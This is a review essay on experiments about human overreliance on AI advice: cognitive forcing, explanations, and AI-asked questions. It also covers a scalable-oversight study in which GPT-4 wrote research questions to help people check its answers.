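Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this kind of cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal and then choose the best low-carbohydrate replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it missed that ingredient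 and suggested replacing a different one.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion at once with an explanation, in one version with a note on how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The remaining three designs put an obstacle in the way:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- People had to give their own answer first and could then update it.
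- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Each participant tried two designs out of a larger set. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The second row shows the error-catch rate, and its fall from 49% to 8% is some of the clearest evidence of overreliance in this literature. Forcing recovered less than half of that loss. People followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it, and their other mistakes did not come from following the AI. On the complete task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing raised correct answers on these meals from 3% to 9%, still half the rate people achieved with no AI.

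Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. Working backwards from the accuracy formula suggests that a fell from about 72% to 67%, though this estimate is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted. If it is about right, the gains and losses from forcing roughly cancelled out with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The same changes would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

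The three obstacles did not differ significantly in their effects. Giving an answer first may therefore have helped only because, like the 30-second wait, it gave people time to look at the plate. The button may help even less, since having to request the AI's answer made no difference in the later experiments with film questions.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. On the meals the AI got wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. This finding rests on correlations, which could also arise because people who distrust an AI check it more. Average ratings were only slightly lower with forcing designs than with plain explanations (3.72 versus 3.91 for trust and 3.62 versus 3.78 for preference, on a five-point scale), and neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the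 forcing designs more complex.

The researchers split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised correct answers to the full task from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rise was from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers worry that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups, and suggest adapting it to the person. But when people only had to find the right ingredient, the gains were nearly equal, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. High scorers also had more room to improve, since with plain explanations they had followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers.

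Other research offers some support for the role of motivation. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes research at Beijing Normal University on how sceptically 1,000 students treated ChatGPT's answers. The students' general willingness to think hard mattered more than their wish to find out whether ChatGPT's claims on a subject were accurate.

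### Making the check cheaper

All of this treats overreliance as a lapse that a good interface corrects. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see it as a choice, though perhaps an unconscious one. People weigh what they would gain by checking the AI against the effort it would take, and they rely on the AI when checking isn't worth it. The paper puts this in words, but a simple version in symbols is that checking pays when

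B × (p_check − p_rely) > C

where B is what a right answer is worth to the person, p_check is the chance of being right after checking, p_rely is the chance of being right by just accepting the AI's answer, and C is the effort of checking. Accepting counts as free.

The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. In some conditions it also explained its suggestion, usually by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

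The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Solving a maze that large alone takes a long time, while following a coloured line and watching for walls is quick. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, left, up, right…") that people had to trace themselves, overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from having no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version made an error by following the AI.

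The benefit of checking also mattered. People relied on wrong suggestions less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If checking always led to the right exit, it would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth ten cents at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. In the last study, people could give up some pay to get an explanation. They gave up more when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

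This account also fits the emissions experiment, where the typing rule made rejection take more effort than acceptance, and the pathologists' heavier reliance on the AI under a countdown. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works because it makes relying on the AI take more effort, although they did not test that. Payments had less effect in the emissions and film experiments than we would expect from the maze results.

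The inequality also implies that as AI improves, p_rely rises and checking brings less benefit, so a sensible reviewer checks less. Errors can then get through even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, a perfect check is worth a hundredth of B. B is only the reviewer's own stake, which may be far smaller than the loss to a company whose customers can read each other's invoices.

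The main limit is that the maze task makes explanations unusually easy to check. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and anyone can see a line going through a wall. Few explanations of code or factual claims are as conclusive or as easy to check. The AI experiments on order, forcing and effort are also from 2021 and 2022, and none used a chatbot that writes fluent reasons for whatever it has concluded.

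### Why explanations often make things worse

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did use such reasons. They preregistered their experiment, recording the plan in advance, and 308 people in the United States took part. Each participant answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so that half were wrong. Some answers came with a supporting explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

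| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone moved the figures in both rows in the same direction, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any. The figures in the bottom row are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

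The explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation. This suggests that adding explanations could undermine an assistant meant to get reviewers to ask questions.

There are three likely reasons why these explanations failed where the coloured path succeeded. They gave reasons for one side only, so by Mussweiler and colleagues' account they would supply more of the thoughts that the answer had already brought to mind. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Twenty-eight of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Finally, a paragraph about population figures does not make the figures easier to verify.

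An easy check helps people only if they notice it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, but it claimed the share was more than two-thirds. Participants reached the right answer 30% of the time with these three explanations, compared with 17% with the consistent ones. So about 70% of the time, they accepted a conclusion that the text in front of them disproved. A question such as "What share of 430 million is 213 million?" would have pointed them to a calculation they could do in their heads. I expect such a question would help, but the experiment did not include one.

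### What the reviewer must not see yet

Judging first is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires the assistant to withhold its verdict, and only until the overseer has judged. The assistant can ask the editor "What did the trial count?", wait for the editor to judge the sentence about the drug, and then give its own verdict. A leading question would defeat the purpose by hinting at that verdict too early.

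Asking for reasons against a conclusion works when a verdict is on the screen, much as it did in the garages. If the assistant gives no verdict, the editor can be asked for reasons against their own first answer. This guards against confirmation bias even when no AI has commented on the item.

Whether a question forces any effort depends on the interface. An editor can ignore a question printed next to the word "true". To prevent this, the software has to keep the "accept" button locked until the editor answers, and it has to require as much effort from editors who accept as from those who reject, or it will repeat the mistake of the emissions experiment. Even then, the editor can type something meaningless with little effort.

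A question also makes checking easier when it shows the reviewer where to look. Asking "How many people died in each group?" saves the editor from searching a long report for the figure that matters, whether or not the assistant also gives a verdict. But if there is a verdict, accepting it is even easier than checking. Without one, the editor has to find the number of deaths or guess.

Experiments on question-asking assistants test different things depending on whether the questions accompany a verdict or replace it. If researchers add questions to a verdict already on the screen, they test whether questions help by prompting objections, increasing effort or making checks easier, and any benefit has to overcome the anchoring effect of the verdict. If they replace the verdict with questions, they remove the anchor and also change how much effort it takes to rely on the assistant. People might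 then catch more errors only because the verdict is missing, and researchers can tell whether the questions added anything only by including another group that gets neither verdict nor questions.

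## What have decision-support experiments found?

Only a few experiments have directly tested an AI's questions, and not all of them measured whether people answered correctly. The others recorded how long people took, what they said about their own thinking, or how they felt about the assistant, none of which shows how accurate their answers were.

### Questions from an AI that never errs

The screen about Britain's equality bill that Microsoft shows designers comes from an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. The published paper lists 204 participants and MIT Media Lab's project page lists 210. Participants read statements about divisive social issues and judged whether each was logically valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from the reasons given. People often judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, so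 the task is prone to confirmation bias even without AI.

The experiment had three conditions. In one, people got no feedback. In another, an AI gave its assessment and a causal explanation of why the argument did or did not hold. In the third, which the researchers call AI-framed questioning, the AI turned the information behind its assessment into a question.

For the argument about the equality bill, an explanation might read, "The repeal of one bill does not show that other government actions would fail." The question version might read, "Does the repeal of one bill show that other government actions would fail?" The information is the same, but the question leaves people to draw the conclusion themselves.

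People recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. According to the project page, questions also increased people's stated desire to check information against other sources, but people who say they want to check something often don't.

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so in the accuracy formula q is 1, the term with b disappears, and accuracy equals a, the reviewer's accuracy on items the AI gets right. Participants had no AI errors to follow or catch, so the experiment cannot measure automation bias or the error-catch rate. It is strong evidence about how questions affect reviewers when the AI is right. These participants used correct information better when it came as a question, even though withholding a verdict should make a correct AI less helpful.

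One possible explanation for this result is that the question led people to work through the argument, as Danry and colleagues hoped. Another is that it made the AI's opinion obvious, and people may have accepted a hint more readily than a plain statement. If so, a wrong question would do more damage than a wrong explanation.

Researchers could test whether people reason an argument through or just take the AI's question as a hint by using an AI that sometimes misjudges arguments. For example, "No reptile has fur and snakes are reptiles, so no snake has fur" is valid, but an AI that wrongly classified it as flawed might ask, "Does being a reptile really rule out fur?" People who reason the argument through would still accept it, while people who take the hint would reject it.

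The gain also concerns flawed statements specifically. A question that begins "does it follow that…" sounds skeptical, and someone who became more suspicious of everything would catch more flawed arguments but also reject more sound ones. To rule out general suspicion as the cause, an experiment has to show that questions don't lower accuracy on sound arguments.

The question of whether the conclusion about the equality bill follows also presupposes a repeal that never happened. Britain's Equality Act 2010 was still in force when the experiment took place. That doesn't matter in a test of logic, but an editor checking the statement for print would need to know it.

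### Questions that come after a verdict

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) used an AI that was often wrong. They recruited 108 people online, none with medical expertise in diabetes, and showed each 20 pairs of meals. For each pair, participants had to pick the meal that would keep the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes more stable.

People answered every item three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's pick without any explanation, and finally after getting one of six kinds of extra help, depending on their group. One group of 18 people got three questions from the AI, while others got, for example, a written explanation or the AI's confidence level. The people who got questions had therefore already seen the AI's pick.

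The researchers published counts of how answers changed after the AI's suggestion, for all six groups together. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| | AI right (1,674 decisions) | AI wrong (486 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person right before the suggestion | 71% | 42% |
| Person right after the suggestion | 80% | 26% |
| Person switched when the AI disagreed | 42% | 46% |
| Person switched when the AI agreed | 5% | 7% |

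The second row gives a and b once people have seen the verdict. In the third row, when the AI disagreed with them, people gave up their own answer slightly more often if the AI was wrong than if it was right, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. The last row suggests that few of these switches were random changes of mind, since people rarely changed an answer that the AI shared.

With the AI's suggestions, people's overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but they would have scored 77.5% by accepting every suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they were also right less often than they had been on their own.

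The answer key may account for part of this. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people working alone were right less than half the time. Under the key, if only one of the two meals gets 20 to 32% of its calories from protein and 20 to 35% from fat, that meal counts as correct. Otherwise, the correct answer is the meal with the smaller share of calories from carbohydrates.

Suppose one meal has 400 calories, with 45 grams of protein, 16 of fat and 19 of carbohydrate. The other has 600 calories, with 35 grams of protein, 20 of fat and 70 of carbohydrate. Under the rule, the first meal has too much protein and slightly too much fat, so the correct answer is the second, although it contains almost four times as much carbohydrate. Many people would choose the first meal, and an AI might well do the same, so some of the AI's "errors" could be sensible answers that are scored as wrong.

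All these figures measure the effect of the AI's verdict alone, before anyone saw a question. They support the finding that people follow an AI when it is wrong, but they don't show whether questions helped people stop doing so.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the group that got questions did not become significantly more accurate (p = 0.302). The researchers give conflicting accounts of how questions affected reliance. In one passage, they report that questions made people significantly more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. In another, they report that questions made people worse at this but improved accuracy, and in the abstract they suggest that questions may have lowered performance. The study is best read as having found no reliable effect of questions on overreliance in either direction.

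The same goes for trust. The text reports a significant fall in trust after the questions, but the results table shows that fall in a different group, which saw a chart of past performance. Average trust in the question group fell from 5.7 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. The first rating also came from a questionnaire about people's previous experience with AI, while people gave the second after using this system.

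The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers chose groups of 18 because that is enough to detect an effect of r = 0.60, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. Most of the effects in the previous section were smaller and came from studies with larger groups.

The timing also made the questions less effective, because people had already answered the item twice by the time they saw one. A participant in another group, whose extra step was to enter confidence ratings, wrote, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase". The radiologists who read X-rays before seeing the AI's flags behaved similarly.

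The content of the questions may have mattered even more. The prompt told a language model to ask how the components of each meal "control", "impact" or "raise" blood sugar. One such question might be, "How could the rice in Meal 1 raise blood sugar?" This helps only people who know the answer or can look it up, and it does not point them to the weakest part of the AI's recommendation.

Some participants doubted the AI after noticing a mistake in its output. Chen and colleagues quote two who saw that it had mentioned a pizza when there was none on the plate. One found the system unreliable, and the other felt like choosing the other meal. Such doubt is useful if the mistake also led the AI to choose the wrong meal, but if the AI chose the right meal for other reasons, the doubt would lead people away from the correct answer.

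*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forms of cognitive forcing applied to an AI's plans for writing tasks. Participants reviewed the AI's plan and draft and said whether there were errors. The study separately measured overall accuracy, missed errors, and unnecessary doubts about error-free work. Scoring the meal experiment this way would have made it much easier to interpret. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only some pairs of designs differed significantly in accuracy or overreliance. Cognitive forcing includes more than questioning, so this result is only indirect evidence about questions.

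### More thinking, with no right answer to count

Many decisions have no known correct answer, at least when people make them. In investing, for example, a reckless portfolio can earn more than a sensible one. Researchers who study such decisions usually ask whether an assistant changed how people thought.

*Extending Chatbots to Probe Users* (2022) describes ProberBot, a chatbot that questions people while they make decisions about stocks. Different types of investors tried a prototype and then gave in-depth interviews. They generally found that it supported their thinking, though whether they wanted such support depended on what they were doing. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) looks back on the project and reports that ProberBot's questions, which followed fixed rules, sometimes had too little to do with what the investor was thinking or about to do.

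In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to respond to what participants had written, and compared this with an assistant that gave recommendations. The 21 participants, most with several years of investing experience, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. They could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Everyone built a first portfolio without AI and then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

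One assistant, RecommendAI, told people which funds to add or remove. The other, ExtendAI, first had them describe their planned trades and their reasons, then returned their text with comments in bold about risks, overlaps and other points they might have missed. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, though in early tests it occasionally did. Its comments were mostly statements, so the only question was the opening request to explain the plan. The experiment is still relevant because ExtendAI responded to people's reasoning rather than telling them what to buy.

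| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt well informed | 71% | 71% |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Got new insights from the assistant | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |

With ExtendAI, people took twice as long and looked at more funds. Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. It may also explain much of the difference in behaviour, because a person who has to justify a trade in writing has a reason to look at more funds, even if no AI reads the justification. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of the AI's comments, the experiment would have needed a group that wrote a plan but got no comments.

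People mostly kept to their own plans after reading the comments. About 23% of the trades they made with ExtendAI were not in their original plan, whereas 45% of the trades with RecommendAI matched a recommendation. These percentages count different things, and Reicherts and colleagues present both as rough proxies for influence. An investor might have bought a recommended fund anyway, and someone who has just written a plan might change it without any help.

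The evidence that decisions improved is weak. The researchers measured how well people spread their money, because diversification reduces risk. Portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but the standard deviations were 5.9 and 4.2, so results varied far more between individuals than between the two assistants. People also spread their money more evenly across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly better across industries with RecommendAI. The study was exploratory and reports no significance tests. The gap in confidence is a difference of four participants out of 21.

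Even a reliable gap in confidence would be hard to interpret, because lower confidence is an improvement only if the decision was poor, and nobody could tell which decisions were poor. The satisfaction ratings don't resolve this, because participants gave them after seeing how their portfolios had performed in a future the researchers had invented. Participants were evenly divided over which assistant they preferred.

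In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of AI as a provocateur on another task without an answer key. Their 24 participants used an AI to make shortlists, as an employer does with job applications. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates and applied the ones the user chose. Beside each suggested factor, some participants also saw a "provocation", one or two sentences describing the factor's risks, biases or limits, or an alternative to it.

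If the AI suggested ranking houses by price per square metre, for instance, a provocation might be a warning that the cheapest ones could need expensive repairs. The researchers deliberately worded the provocations as plain factual warnings, which makes them closer to short critiques than to questions. Each provocation accompanied an AI suggestion.

The study found that provocations can make people think critically, including about their own thinking. It found signs of this at every level of Bloom's taxonomy, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. This evidence is mainly qualitative. The effect depended on the urgency and importance of the task, the user's expertise and sense of responsibility, and whether the user could act on the provocation. That last condition also applies to questions. For example, an editor without the full trial report can't do much with "How many people died in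 each group?"

Drosos and colleagues were also concerned with "mechanised convergence", the tendency of generative AI users to produce similar work. They cite research in which programmers, story writers and consultants produced less varied work when they used it. Researchers can measure this form of dependence without knowing the correct answers. Ten employers who independently shortlist from the same applications should produce somewhat different lists, but if all ten adopt the AI's factors, any fault in those factors affects every list, much as a bad suggested label affects every labeller who sees it. Drosos and colleagues conclude that provocations can counteract this tendency, but their study had 24 participants and can give only an early indication.

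In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) ran a lab study with 80 people and found that assistants that ask reflection questions based on expert knowledge guided users better. The assistants were intended for tasks such as research and strategic planning, where it is hard to infer from better guidance how many errors users would catch.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compares two conversational agents that people use before making a decision. The experimental agent tracks which kinds of thought a person has neglected, such as personal experience or outside circumstances, and asks exploratory questions about them. It also asks Socratic follow-up questions about ideas the person has raised. The study's two research questions concern the reflective language people use and how they perceive the conversation, not whether they decide correctly.

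*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses Socratic questioning to teach logic. Logic questions have right answers, so a chatbot that teaches logic could be judged by whether people answer them correctly. In the paper's questionnaire, participants say which of two chatbots strayed further from the topic, which gave more guidance and which better helped them understand whether a sentence was logically valid. Their answers are useful for designing a chatbot, but people's belief that they have understood is weak evidence of understanding. In the film experiments, for example, people with a wrong AI became much more confident.

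### The studies side by side

None of the studies below measured how many of an AI's errors people caught when it asked them questions instead of giving a verdict. Danry and colleagues did not include AI errors, and Chen and colleagues showed people the verdict before the questions.

| Study | Questions and verdict | Did the AI err? | Measured | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Questions replaced a stated verdict, but could hint at it | Never | Accuracy in judging logic | **Accuracy:** people spotted more flawed statements than with explanations or no feedback |
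| Chen and colleagues | Questions followed a verdict | In 22.5% of decisions | Accuracy, reliance and trust | **Accuracy:** no significant gain from questions, and conflicting accounts of reliance |
| *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* | Cognitive forcing accompanied an AI's plan | In some plans and drafts | Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance | **Accuracy:** only some designs differed significantly |
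| *Extending Chatbots to Probe Users* | Questions during the user's own decision | No answer key | Interviews | **Reflection:** investors generally said that the chatbot supported their thinking |
| Reicherts and colleagues | Comments on the user's plan replaced recommendations | No answer key | Time, trades, diversification and ratings | **Reflection:** people took longer and examined more funds, with no clear gain in decision quality |
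| Drosos and colleagues | Warnings accompanied suggestions | No answer key | Mainly people's accounts of their thinking | **Reflection:** warnings could prompt critical thinking |

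## Do AI-written questions help people check a stronger AI's answers?

Oversight is hardest when the AI knows more than the person checking it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model writing code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways such people can still judge correctly, usually with AI help. AI-written research questions look promising because a reviewer who doesn't know the answer may still be able to look up the facts it depends on.

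In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people an AI's answers to specialist questions and gave half of the participants a list of AI-written questions to research. Participants who received the list did not end up with the right answer more often than those who didn't.

Everyone in the main experiment saw an answer that the AI had itself chosen and then argued for, a setup called open consultancy. In many earlier experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue, and it was right only half the time, so a reviewer who always believed it would score 50%. In open consultancy, that reviewer would match the AI's own score, which is much harder to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also calls open consultancy the cleaner baseline, because an AI defending an answer it would not endorse may be an artificially weak adviser.

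Recchia and colleagues were also cautious about easy successes because of their reanalysis of conversations from an earlier experiment, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they never consulted the chatbot, and those who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who didn't (4.5 against 5.6). This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. That strategy takes no skill at spotting the AI's mistakes, and it works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

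### Forty-eight questions, twenty minutes each

The researchers therefore chose subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each subject had 12 questions with two possible answers. Experts wrote or checked the questions, and the researchers reworded those from textbooks so that nobody could find them by pasting them into a search engine. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers selected questions so that it answered exactly nine of the 12 correctly in each subject. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

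The participants were 106 freelancers in the UK who had already done a small version of the task satisfactorily. For each question, they went through these steps:

1. They read the question and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning. Half of the participants also got six research questions, which GPT-4 had written after reading that answer. Everyone then moved the slider again.
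3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no AI tools, and moved the slider a last time.

This adds up to about 16 hours of research per person over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. Few experiments on AI advice give people nearly that much time to find a mistake.

GPT-4 had sensible instructions for writing the research questions. It was told that the answer might be wrong or might overlook something in the problem, and it had to write questions that a web search could settle and whose answers would help decide between the two options. It also had to mark each question as high, medium or low priority and give a reason.

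### The funeral sentence

One item was to pick the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." They differed in one word, *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. GPT-4 translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose A. This was correct, since *klaku* means to weep and *krixa* means to cry out.

In shortened form, its six research questions were:

- What exactly does *klaku* mean? (high priority)
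- What exactly does *krixa* mean? (high)
- Does the opening phrase mean "At the funeral, I"? (medium)
- Does the rest of the sentence mean "can only"? (medium)
- Is there a better translation than either option? (low)
- Could an idiom or nuance affect the translation? (low)

Answering the first two questions is enough to decide between A and B. The next two can't help, because they concern words that both options share, and the fifth is about a translation that nobody could choose. So at least half the list didn't follow the instruction to help with that decision. A participant could also have come up with the two useful questions without help. One screen recording shows someone typing both words into a search engine together and opening a dictionary entry for *krixa*.

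The notes on priority also repeated parts of GPT-4's verdict. According to the note on *krixa*, the word's meaning was critical to finding out whether option B "incorrectly translates the action of crying as screaming". Another note mentioned that the AI assistant seemed confident about the opening phrase. A participant could have guessed from the list alone that GPT-4 preferred A.

### Slightly worse with questions

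A participant's judgment counted as correct if their final probability for the right answer was above 50%. A second measure used log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the participant assigned to the right answer. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. The table shows accuracy and the average rise in log-odds from the first slider setting to the last. The researchers ran the experiment in two waves and made some changes in between.

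| | With questions | Without questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, first wave (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| Accuracy, second wave (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Rise in log-odds, everyone | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| Rise in log-odds, first wave | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| Rise in log-odds, second wave | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

None of the three main comparisons planned in advance showed a significant difference between the groups. The third, not in the table, was the final log-odds, which averaged 1.15 with questions and 1.31 without. Neither group beat the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every answer.

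A more elaborate statistical model, also planned in advance, did find a difference. It adjusted for item difficulty and people's experience in the subjects, and estimated that the question group improved less (B = −0.16 in log-odds, p = 0.010). Someone who started at 50% would end at about 73% instead of 76%.

That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the model accounts for differences in people's starting accuracy but not in how much they learn from research. The simpler comparison in the table, which uses one average per person, gives p = 0.09. The data weakly suggest slight harm but don't establish it.

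In the same model, people without questions gained about 0.77 in log-odds between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research, and people with questions gained 0.21 less. The list of questions therefore seems to have made the research itself roughly a quarter less productive.

The 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong matter most for oversight. Accuracy on these did not differ significantly between people with and without the questions, so the questions did not detectably help people catch GPT-4's errors. The questions seem to have made people more sceptical only of its right answers. In an exploratory analysis, people with questions moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than people without them, but moved as much towards its wrong answers (p = 0.028 for the difference in pattern).

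### How big a benefit could the experiment have missed?

A result that is not significant can still hide a useful effect. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference in accuracy, but a rough one follows from its averages and standard deviations (0.06 with questions and 0.04 without), assuming 53 people in each group:

standard error = √(0.06²/53 + 0.04²/53) ≈ 0.01

95% interval = −0.01 ± 1.98 × 0.01 ≈ −0.03 to +0.01

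The true effect was therefore probably between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of one. The published averages are rounded, and the p-value of 0.19 implies a gap slightly larger than one point, which would move the interval down a little.

Recchia and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect an improvement of about eight points, or four more correct answers out of 48. The interval clearly rules out an improvement that large. It even rules out an improvement much larger than half a correct answer per person, at least for these items, this version of GPT-4 and questions added to its verdict.

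The interval constrains the error-catch rate less tightly, because GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the items. If the questions affected only those items, a one-point overall gain would mean a four-point gain in the error-catch rate. If the questions also made people reject some correct answers, the same overall gain would mean a larger gain in the error-catch rate. The direct comparison on the 12 wrong items shows no sign of such a gain, but with so few items it could have missed a modest change.

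### Two waves, two sets of rules

In the first wave, people with questions did significantly worse on all three measures, and in the second the difference disappeared. The researchers changed the rules between waves because they thought the first set was flawed. People in the first wave got a flat fee, and if they finished early, they had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer. People in the second wave got a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could stop early or take longer, though few went beyond 20 minutes.

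The evidence that money and flexibility removed the harm is weak. A significant result in one wave and not in the other doesn't show that the waves differed. By the same rough method as above, the effect on accuracy changed by about three points between waves, with a standard error of about two, so chance could easily explain the change. The second wave was also small, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about five.

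### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in the second wave too, despite the bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

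Participants' notes fit this account. In the shorter version of the paper, published in the proceedings of a 2026 AI conference, Recchia and colleagues quote several people who used the questions as a list of things to confirm and became more confident in a wrong answer. One worked through all the research questions, found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the answer must be right. Another researched each question to see whether the result agreed with the AI, and it did.

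Some of this may have been reasonable. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of GPT-4's answer, and 20 minutes of searching would expose half of all wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

An unbiased person would then become more confident in GPT-4 whenever the search found nothing against its answer, even when GPT-4 was wrong. Confidence should rise much less if the search was unlikely to expose a mistake. If it would expose only one wrong answer in ten, confidence should rise only to 0.77. Bias means treating a weak search as a strong one, and the experiment doesn't show how strong people's searches were. The notes suggest that at least some people overestimated their searches. For example, the person who found nothing to dispute GPT-4's answer put its probability at 100%.

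### Ten people without AI

Ten other people did the same research with no AI answer and no questions. They averaged 0.73, about the same as both main groups. Two of them scored 0.896 and 0.875, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 0.500 and 0.583.

This group had ten people, so its average is uncertain by about nine points either way, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, its scores varied far more than those of the people who saw GPT-4's answers without questions, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.04. The smaller spread is what we would expect if GPT-4's answers drew everyone who saw them without questions towards the same right and wrong conclusions.

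An average of 0.73 doesn't show how the ten did on the items GPT-4 got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have answered about nine of those 12 correctly, making them a far more useful second check than the equal scores suggest. If the same items were hard for everyone, this advantage would be smaller.

### Why didn't the questions help?

With six questions and 20 minutes, people had just over three minutes for each question. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the list divided people's attention, and that some followed it mechanically even though the instructions said to use only what seemed useful. This fits the finding that the shortfall arose during the research. But distraction is a weaker explanation for the lack of benefit. In the second wave, the questions no longer did harm, yet people who had them still did no better than people without them.

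The questions were often poor. For each of the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong, an expert in the subject judged which of the six questions would probably lead a layperson towards the right answer. Adding up the published judgments by subject gives:

| Subject | Questions likely to help, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 |
| Evidence law | 8 |
| Contract law | 6 |
| Lojban | 4 |

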